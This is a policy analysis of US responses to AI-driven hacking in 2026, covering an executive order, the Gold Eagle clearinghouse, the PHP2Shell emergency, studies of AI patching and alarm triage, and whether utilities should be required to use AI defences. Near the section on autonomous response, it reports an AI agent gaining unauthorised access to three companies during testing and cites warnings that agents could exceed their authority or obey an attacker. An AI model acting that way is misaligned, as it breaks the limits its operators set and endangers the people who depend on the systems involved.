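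Defenders soon lacked time to deal with all the flaws that AI was finding. Much critical infrastructure depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. These volunteers said AI-generated bug reports had overwhelmed them, and some of the reports were startlingly accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, though a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly raise that average. Still, when an attack comes before the patch, AI would help more by finding the flaw first or detecting the intrusion than by speeding up patching.

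Members of Congress responded mostly by asking the government to help defenders. In May a group of lawmakers sent the White House seven recommendations, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). They wanted it to help infrastructure operators install patches and to give more trusted defenders access to advanced models. They also asked where Congress might need to pass new laws. In a letter published by Senate Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer gave the Department of Homeland Security until 1 July to produce a plan for responding to AI-enabled hacking. He noted that CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director during President Trump's second term.

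### Encouragement without money

The White House had started encouraging companies to use AI defences a year earlier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on infrastructure owners, especially those with "limited financial resources", to protect their office and control systems with AI, according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*. But the plan proposed no new spending and did not explain how a utility with little money would buy or maintain such a system.

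CyberScoop noted at the time that AI could not do security work without a lot of expert help. Models have improved greatly since then, but a utility still has to pay for one and decide which of its machines the model may access.

The plan also addressed attacks on the AI systems themselves. For safety-critical uses, it recommended systems that can detect a drop in their own performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from. It did not define "safety-critical", so a water utility could not tell whether the advice applied to it.

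The government's cyber strategy of March 2026 continued this approach. President Biden's 2023 strategy had called for mandatory security standards for critical infrastructure and for making software companies liable for insecure products. The 2026 strategy avoids discussing new regulations or liabilities for US companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

### The executive order of June 2026

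Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He had postponed it two weeks earlier over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems and expand federal services that support AI-enabled defensive tools.

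CISA also had to "facilitate access" to security tools for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Operators do not have to accept the tools, and CISA's directives do not bind them.

The tools can include, where appropriate, "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can volunteer to show the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners get it early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

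The order provides no new money. It gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grants could go to applicants developing AI that finds flaws. Such grants would help companies that build the tools, but a rural hospital would still need money to run one. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it was unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse or for the expanded services to states and local authorities.

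Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The memorandum comes closer to requiring AI adoption than anything in the order, but it applies only inside government and covers national security work in general rather than cyber defence specifically.

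### Which deadlines the agencies met

CISA issued its new patching directive, BOD 26-04, in June, before the 2 July deadline. The directive lets agencies choose their tools, but its three-day deadlines give them a good reason to automate the work.

The Treasury also had until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the White House announced it on 14 July and described it as already operating. The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, but the clearinghouse may have been running earlier.

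Officials had until 1 August to design the classified test and the voluntary arrangement with AI developers. On 4 August, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) said that basic questions about the arrangement remained.

All these deadlines applied to the government's own preparations. The order set no deadline for hospitals or utilities to adopt an AI defence, and it did not require CISA to count how many had one. CISA could therefore meet its deadline by publishing documents, even if no small utility became safer.

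### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is meant to stop defenders from duplicating work on the same flaws. It collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it then sends selected reports to VINCE, an older platform that the security centre CERT/CC runs to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Engineers from government and industry help decide which flaws to fix first.

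The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", but did not say in its launch statement how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or fixed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government needed to establish a baseline at once, or "nobody will ever know if this helped". The lack of a baseline has also made many older security mandates hard to judge.

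Companies do not have to report anything to Gold Eagle. Moussouris expects Gold Eagle to have little control over who scans what, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers. A US law that made reporting compulsory would apply to some of these researchers, but not to those abroad.

Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and warned that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The government would also create an obvious target for spies and criminals by collecting unpatched flaws in one database, because an attacker who broke in could exploit many products at once.

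Other experts disagreed about whether the government should do this work at all. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing a great job. He would rather the government restore CISA's staff and its partnerships with infrastructure operators, many of which the Trump administration had frozen.

Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, saw more value in the government telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Chainguard runs Athena, a private system for coordinating work on open-source flaws, so he has some stake in limiting Gold Eagle's role. But his suggestion makes sense, because the government often knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

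Companies also had legal reasons to hesitate. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that can protect companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. When the clearinghouse launched, the law was due to expire in 11 weeks. A senior White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that the law, even while in force, covered reports sent through a university-run platform. Two weeks after the launch, the government still had not published guidance on how companies could take part or how it would protect what they submitted.

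### The task force and the November announcement

In October 2026 the White House turned to a new AI task force. CISA was absent from public discussion of the group (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Their concern is reasonable because the June order had made CISA responsible for getting AI tools to those operators.

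On 26 November the White House announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to modernise federal systems and protect critical infrastructure, in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (White House, 2026). The day before, the news site Townhall had described new hires and initiatives in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026). The government would need a law, a regulation or a contract, not just an announcement, to oblige a utility to do anything.

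### Tools that the government can take away

Even operators that want to use the most capable models can't be sure of keeping access to them. In June 2026, the month of the executive order, the government forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the decision weeks later.

In an August letter, five Democratic senators warned that if infrastructure operators cannot predict whether they will have access to US models, "they will plan around that uncertainty" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Operators might, for example, avoid building the models into critical work. The senators were criticising the government's oversight of AI developers, but their point also applies to any future mandate. If a rule required a hospital to use a particular model and the government then suspended that model, the hospital would break the rule through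 no fault of its own and might lose a defence it depended on. A mandate would therefore need to accept several tools, or at least allow a substitute during a suspension.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the order giving some companies access before others. According to Legis1, Guariglia calls this a "tiered regime", in which companies on good terms with the administration get frontier tools while others are left out. Early access for a few can be justified while a model is too dangerous to release widely. But large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the organisations with the weakest defences are often small. Representative Andy Ogles has said that a House subcommittee will examine how CISA turns early access into practical guidance for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

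### A bill that would bind CISA

Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act would require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors within nine months of the bill becoming law, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* gave the deadline as one year. CISA would also have to assess each sector's exposure to threats such as AI-enhanced attacks, and revise the plans every two years. The bill would not require companies to adopt AI.

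A 2024 presidential memorandum already required agencies to update their plans every two years, but they have not kept to that schedule, and some plans are more than ten years old. Warner's bill would put the requirement into statute and make CISA send each finished plan to Congress, so Congress could more easily notice a missed deadline. But utilities could still refuse any AI defences that a plan recommends.

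Other proposals in Congress would regulate AI developers. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill that would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 draft that covers security testing of frontier models. These could make models safer to release but would not require anyone to use a model for defence.

### Regulators and informal pressure

New York's financial regulator has gone a little further. It advises the companies it licenses to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster, based on an updated assessment of their risks, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The advice does not tell them to buy AI, but a bank that decides it must patch much faster may conclude that it needs AI to do so, and its examiners may start asking about AI. US banks came to buy endpoint monitoring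 in much the same way.

Federal contracts could also require some companies to use AI defences, even though Congress has never voted on the matter. K&L Gates expects federal contractors to face new security requirements after the June order, possibly including expectations about AI-enabled defences.

California has so far chosen to offer support. Governor Gavin Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure.

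The preamble to the EU's NIS2 directive also urges governments to promote AI that could improve the detection and prevention of attacks, and suggests that organisations adopt such tools where appropriate. The preamble creates no duties of its own. The binding articles require organisations to manage their risks but largely let them choose the technology.

### The case for compulsion

The economic argument for mandates is that a company that neglects its security can harm others. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that much US infrastructure is privately owned, but the risks to it are often a shared public concern.

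Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small utility could buy an AI monitoring service for $50,000 a year. The service would cut the utility's own expected losses by $30,000 a year and its customers' by $100,000. The utility would probably decline because it would lose $20,000 a year, even though it and its customers together would be $80,000 a year better off.

Another argument for mandates is that some organisations, like the water utilities that left their controllers exposed, do very little until someone forces them to. Faster attacks make such delays more dangerous. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that patch management "has to speed way up".

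None of these people or agencies called for an order to use AI. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy made the clearest official case for compulsion, but it argued for mandatory security standards in general and came out three years before Mythos. An AI mandate would also need a regulator with power over the companies concerned. The TSA could probably impose one on pipelines quickly under its emergency powers. FERC could order a new standard for the power grid, though that might take years. The EPA would probably need a new law before it could impose a mandate on water utilities.

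### Voluntary access, subsidies and liability

In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House argues that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the 2025 Action Plan on similar grounds, calling the Biden administration's "command and control" approach to AI a failed model and blaming such thinking for Europe's weak technology industry.

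This is mainly an argument against regulating companies that develop AI. A rule that made utilities buy AI defences would give those companies more customers, so it would not stifle them in the same way. The stronger objection to such a rule is that a regulator in Washington may not know which utilities can use the tools well.

If the utility in the example has nobody to answer the alarms, the benefits might be only a tenth as large, or $13,000 a year in total. An order would still make it spend $50,000, whereas a subsidy of slightly more than $20,000 would persuade it to buy the service only if the service worked well.

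Liability would have a similar effect. If the utility had to compensate customers for their losses, it would save $130,000 a year by buying a service that worked and only $13,000 by buying one it couldn't use. It would therefore have a reason to find out which outcome was more likely.

Both alternatives have weaknesses. Subsidies need money that neither the Action Plan nor the June order provided. Liability has little influence on a small utility that could never pay for the damage, and a court might take years to decide whether its security had been reasonable. The 2023 strategy proposed shifting liability to software companies, which can usually afford more security staff than a small town can. A company that had to pay for damage caused by flaws in its code would have a strong reason to search that code with AI before release, and every customer would benefit from the fixes.

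Some utilities may not need much persuading to use AI for defence. One speaker from the electricity industry told S&P Global that utilities should defend themselves with the same models that attackers use. For utilities that are willing but lack money or staff, an order would add a deadline without supplying either. The lawmakers who wrote to the White House in May wanted to give such operators practical help with installing patches. Operators will need more of that help as AI finds more flaws.

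## What the record implies for requiring AI defences

No US regulator has ordered companies to use AI defences, so there are no compliance figures or breach data for such an order. There is evidence from 2026 on how well AI finds flaws, writes patches, detects intrusions, and responds to them without a human, which are jobs that an order might cover. AI has done best at finding flaws. There is very little public evidence on letting it respond alone.

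### How well AI does each job

The programming language PHP is a well-documented case of AI finding flaws in real software. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how the non-profit scanned the language with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and joined an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. The security firm Calif began an audit under that programme on 30 July. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

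AI-assisted research has also greatly increased the number of reports that people must check. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for each published flaw. This ratio doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, because some reports didn't come from AI and a duplicate can be correct. The foundation uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision. It took on two more people for security work between July and September.

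AI has done much worse in tests of writing patches. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analyses about 320 AI-written patches for Java programs. Only 24.8 per cent removed the flaw and kept the program working. Another 10.3 per cent passed the functional tests but left the program open to attack. So about 29 per cent of the patches that passed those tests had not fixed the flaw, and a company that relied on the tests alone would have installed them.

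Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether AI patches stopped the known crash and passed the tests that the software's developers had written for the real fix. The patches often stopped the crash but usually failed the developers' tests. For example, a PHP function that makes lists of numbers crashed on certain mixed inputs. A patch that rejects all mixed inputs stops the crash, but it also rejects some that PHP is supposed to accept, so it could break working websites.

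Neither study is a good guide to the best models of late 2026. The first appeared in March, and Le and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a 2025 model. They found that newer models did only slightly better on the developers' tests, but today's failure rates are probably lower.

Detecting intrusions usually means sorting alarms, because monitoring software raises far more than staff can investigate. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI tools 1,247 alarms, of which 225 came from an attack. The tools had to search the records and either dismiss each alarm or pass it to a human analyst. Five common designs missed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alarms. They often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong.

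The researchers then built a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third acts as judge. With the same model, this system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alarms and passed 18.4 per cent of all alarms to analysts. It did almost as well with a small, freely available model, so a good tool may not need an expensive model.

However, the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no false alarms. A simple filter that passed on only alarms from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alarms, slightly more than the new design, although nobody could have known in advance which rules to choose. Nearly all the attack alarms came from early scanning. Only two came from the intruder gaining greater control of a machine, so a tool could have missed both and still scored 99 per cent.

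*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a more favourable result. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alarms correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another. But only five of the 35 alarms in the second test were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. A tool that dismissed every alarm in that test would have scored 86 per cent.

Real networks have a much lower share of attacks than either test. The new design wrongly passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless alarms, or 1.2 per cent. If that rate held at a company with 10,000 harmless alarms a day, analysts would still get about 120 of them. That is a big improvement on 10,000, but still far too many for a utility with nobody to look at them.

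A tool that acts without a human would solve that problem, but if it disconnected a machine after each of those mistakes, it would do so needlessly about 120 times a day. An office could reconnect a laptop fairly easily, but a wrongly disconnected controller might stop a pump. In the opinion article *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) warn that AI agents with power over utility equipment could fail, exceed their authority or obey an attacker. They point out that Google's Gemini gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing. That is evidence that AI agents can take harmful actions their developers did not expect, but it does not show how often a defensive product would do so.

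### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The PHP flaws that became known as PHP2Shell show that finding a flaw may take much less time than fixing it. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. The security team considered several solutions, but each had a drawback, such as breaking old websites or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, so the work repeatedly stalled.

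The August reports supplied that proof, and the fix became the foundation's top priority. The foundation still took 71 days to release it, on 21 October, and staff eventually worked through weekends. AI had made the danger clear, but people had to choose between imperfect solutions in code that nearly every PHP request uses.

OpenAI claims that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the known dates support the claim. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded the first known attack attempt on a decoy server on 17 October, more than two months after the August reports and four days before the patches. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

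In the final days, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation also says that the software company Chainguard published the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it.

Website owners then had to install the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and whether it had worked. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive official fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The security commentator Adrian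 Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs inside routers and other equipment, whose owners may not know it is there.

The October fix was also incomplete. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which was left over from PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing a patch for it on the morning of 19 November, almost four weeks later (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Human experts can also write incomplete patches, so comparing AI patches with perfect ones would be unfair.

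The known damage was small given how common the software is. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the security company Dream, which found an apparently AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency response was an overreaction. The flaws were hard to exploit on busy servers, which probably limited the harm, but many owners had also patched quickly or taken their sites offline. The number of victims doesn't show how much each of these helped.

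Fixing flaws was already a bottleneck before Mythos, and AI is making it worse by finding more flaws and proving that they are dangerous. PHP's developers had been stuck on this fix since 2024. Organisations were also falling behind on patches in Verizon's data, which CyberScoop says ended in October 2025, before Mythos. An order to scan for flaws with AI would increase the backlog unless it also helped people to test and install the fixes.

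### Five questions for an AI mandate

A regulator can check only some kinds of compliance from outside. CISA could scan agencies' web servers for missing patches, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows PHP updates every hour by country and version. Tracking versions still leaves gaps, because some servers hide their version and some suppliers patch old software without changing its version number. CISA had to rely on the agencies' own reports about network devices, and an AI detection product inside a network is similarly hard to see. A better check for an AI product would be to stage a harmless attack and see whether anyone responds.

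A rule that named the best AI design might be out of date before its first deadline. The grid standards still contain password rules much like those that NIST has dropped, and AI changes far faster than passwords. A rule that required only "AI-based detection" would accept weak designs along with strong ones. In the alarm test, one design missed 3 per cent of attack alarms, while others using the same model missed 40 per cent.

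Some operators may lack the staff, money and supplier support to adopt AI defences. Most major federal agencies said they lacked the resources to meet the 2021 logging order, and water utilities are usually much smaller. James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, said many local water facilities have about 12 employees, one of whom handles security in his spare time (McKay 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Such a utility also depends on its equipment suppliers, who may refuse to support controllers connected to an unapproved AI tool.

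The chip-card rule worked partly because the less secure party paid for counterfeit fraud. Under a simple AI mandate with no such liability rule, a water utility could buy a poor product, comply with the law and leave its customers without water after an attack, and the supplier would still be paid. Lawmakers could make suppliers cover some of the losses when a product fails a test it was sold to pass, though suppliers would then charge more and might avoid the riskiest customers.

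South Korean banks had to rewrite their websites before suppliers could remove a dangerous feature from required software. To avoid such delays, a utility should be able to switch off an AI tool the same hour it fails, without breaking the law, and run its plant without it. Cilluffo and Sellers similarly want essential services to be able to continue when operators disconnect AI. The utility should also stay within the law if the government suspends the model behind its tool.

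### Two rules for a water utility

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two rules for 1,000 mid-sized water utilities. The first gives each utility 180 days to install an AI detection product. The second gives each utility 14 days to close any internet-facing flaw that attackers are known to be using, in any way that works, such as patching it or disconnecting the machine.

All the numbers in this comparison are assumptions, though some are based on earlier results. The utilities would suffer 40 disruptive attacks a year without either rule.

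- For the AI rule, 70 per cent of utilities comply on time. That is about the share of major federal agencies that met the endpoint monitoring target, with more than two years and some extra money, so it is generous. The product costs $50,000 a year. Only 30 per cent of the utilities that buy it have someone to act on its alarms, and it stops 80 per cent of attacks on those that do.
- For the flaw rule, 60 per cent comply on time, slightly more than the share of critical flaws that agencies fixed within a week. Compliance costs $10,000 a year. Half of all attacks use an exposed flaw of this kind, and half of those come late enough for the rule to stop them.

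| | Install an AI product | Close exposed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can verify | A purchase, and the utility's word that the product works | The result of a scan |
| Compliance on time | 70% | 60% |
| Share of attacks stopped at utilities that comply | 24% | 25% |
| Attacks prevented, out of 40 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Total yearly cost | $35 million | $6 million |
| Cost per attack prevented | $5.2 million | $1 million |

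The two rules prevent about the same number of attacks, but the AI rule costs almost six times as much. The result depends heavily on how many utilities can act on the alarms. If 80 per cent could, perhaps because they shared a monitoring centre, the AI rule would prevent about 18 attacks at a cost of $2 million each. The flaw rule could prevent at most 10, even with perfect compliance. If the product's price also fell to $25,000, the AI rule would cost about the same per attack prevented as the flaw rule and prevent three times as many attacks.

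The flaw rule would prevent fewer attacks if fewer of them start with an exposed flaw. If the share is 31 per cent, Verizon's figure for all industries, the rule would prevent about four attacks a year. One reason to assume a higher share for water is that the summer's attackers targeted controllers exposed to the internet.

The rules would also fail in different ways. Under the AI rule, a utility might ignore the alarms, a bad update might disable its computers, or an attacker might get in through the product itself. Under the flaw rule, the utility might block the scanner without fixing the flaw, disconnect a controller that staff need to reach at night, or patch one without testing and stop a pump. The flaw rule would not protect against stolen passwords or flaws that nobody knew about.

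The flaw rule would also have to treat an exposed controller as a problem, even if it had every available patch. An attacker who can reach a controller with no password, or a default one, may not need a software flaw.

On these assumptions, the regulator should start with the flaw rule because it is cheaper and easier to check. The FBI's view of current attacks supports this. Jason Bilnoski, an official in the FBI's cyber division, said that basic measures such as MFA would still prevent AI-enabled attacks (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). The FBI is adopting AI agents for its own work, so it evidently doesn't regard basic measures as a reason to avoid such agents.

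### Could AI avoid the problems of past mandates?

An AI mandate would differ from earlier ones because the required product could do some of the work itself. Agencies missed many past deadlines because they lacked people to list devices, install patches, correct data or read alarms. An intrusion detection system from 2009 was useless without an analyst to investigate its alarms, but an AI tool can investigate them itself. A tool that a utility buys this year may also be much better next year without any extra effort by the utility. If so, the share of organisations that use the technology effectively might no longer depend on how many experts they employ, and the 30 per cent in the comparison would be far too low.

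Some of the evidence supports requiring AI defences. The best design in the alarm test reduced the analysts' work by more than 80 per cent and missed few attacks, though the test was easy. AI could also have helped website owners find where they were running PHP, and it could probably fill in much of the paperwork that auditors demand.

But many earlier delays had little to do with a shortage of labour. Agencies had to wait for new firewalls and for their email vendors, and power companies have to wait for planned shutdowns. At PHP, people with access to some of the best AI tools took 71 days to choose and release a fix. AI can reduce the work behind such a decision, but someone still has to accept the risk of breaking customers' websites. Past failures therefore seem more relevant to machinery than to office networks and alarm sorting.

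Rapid improvement is also a weak argument for requiring a particular kind of product. Attackers get better models too, so a utility that installs a tool to meet a deadline and then neglects it could fall behind within months. If AI makes security work cheap, it will also make the flaw rule cheaper to follow. A utility could use AI to find its exposed machines and plan the repairs, and could switch tools when a better one appeared, so the regulator would get much of the benefit of AI without requiring its use.

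Detection is the main exception, because closing known flaws does nothing about an intruder who is already inside. A regulator could require utilities to notice a staged intrusion within, say, four hours. A large utility might meet that standard with its own analysts and a small one with an AI service. AI might make these staged intrusions cheap enough to run every year.

Dependence on a few suppliers could be a bigger problem with AI defences than it was with older security software. Several AI products may use the same underlying model, so a utility association that bought from four companies might still depend on a single model. If that model had a blind spot, or the government suspended it, all four products could fail together. A regulator would need to ask suppliers which model they use and whether they can switch to another.

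### CISA's capacity in 2026

CISA can't give water utilities orders, so it would have to run scans or inspections for another regulator, probably the Environmental Protection Agency. It has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

The agency is trying to rebuild. In September it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), enough to replace about a quarter of those who left. In October it began a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). But the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions. Congress had not settled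 the budget by mid-November, and temporary funding was due to last until 11 December.

Staff who work directly with utilities are under particular pressure. McKay reports that in late August CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. The agency called the assessments redundant. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that CISA had become less responsive. Members of Congress have asked GAO to investigate the effect of the cuts.

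A rough calculation suggests that CISA could more easily help enforce a rule checked by scanning than one that requires inspecting AI products. Scanning 1,000 utilities is mostly automatic. If 400 of them missed the deadline in a year and each needed two days of a specialist's time, the follow-up would take 800 working days, or about four full-time staff. Checking an AI product properly, including a staged attack, might take a specialist five days at each utility. Checking all 1,000 would take 5,000 days, or about 23 staff. These times are guesses, but a site inspection would clearly take longer than a phone call about a scan.

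Even a reduced agency could supply four people, provided it keeps its scanning teams. Finding 23 specialists who understand both AI and water plants would be much harder. Even before the cuts, DHS had fallen far behind on its assessments of the most important federal systems. CISA could inspect a random tenth of the utilities with two or three people, which would at least show whether the other utilities' reports were believable.

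### What a better rule would contain

The record supports rules that set a required result and let operators decide whether to use AI to reach it. Such a rule could require operators to pass a scan for exposed flaws within days, or to detect and respond to a staged attack within hours. Deadlines should depend on the work involved, allowing days to disconnect a machine or change a setting and years to replace equipment. An operator that cannot patch a machine safely should be able to protect it in another way.

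Small operators need money and staff before the compliance period starts. A monitoring centre shared by dozens of utilities would probably do more good than a separate product at each, because staff would be on duty at all hours to respond to alarms. The regulator should publish which utilities have access to such help, so that Congress can tell whether those that fail to act are unwilling or unable.

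Where operators choose AI tools, suppliers should release updates in stages and disclose which AI model each product uses. A tool could isolate an office laptop without approval, but a person should approve any change to a pump or valve until field tests show that the tool's mistakes cause less harm than waiting for approval. Operators should practise running the plant with the tool switched off.

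Finally, the regulator should count incidents for a year before the rule starts, then introduce it in stages, choosing at random which utilities go first. This would leave some utilities unprotected for longer, which may be hard to justify if attacks are frequent. But scarce help could go to the first group immediately, and comparing incidents between the groups would give far better evidence of whether the rule works than the federal government has for any of its past directives.
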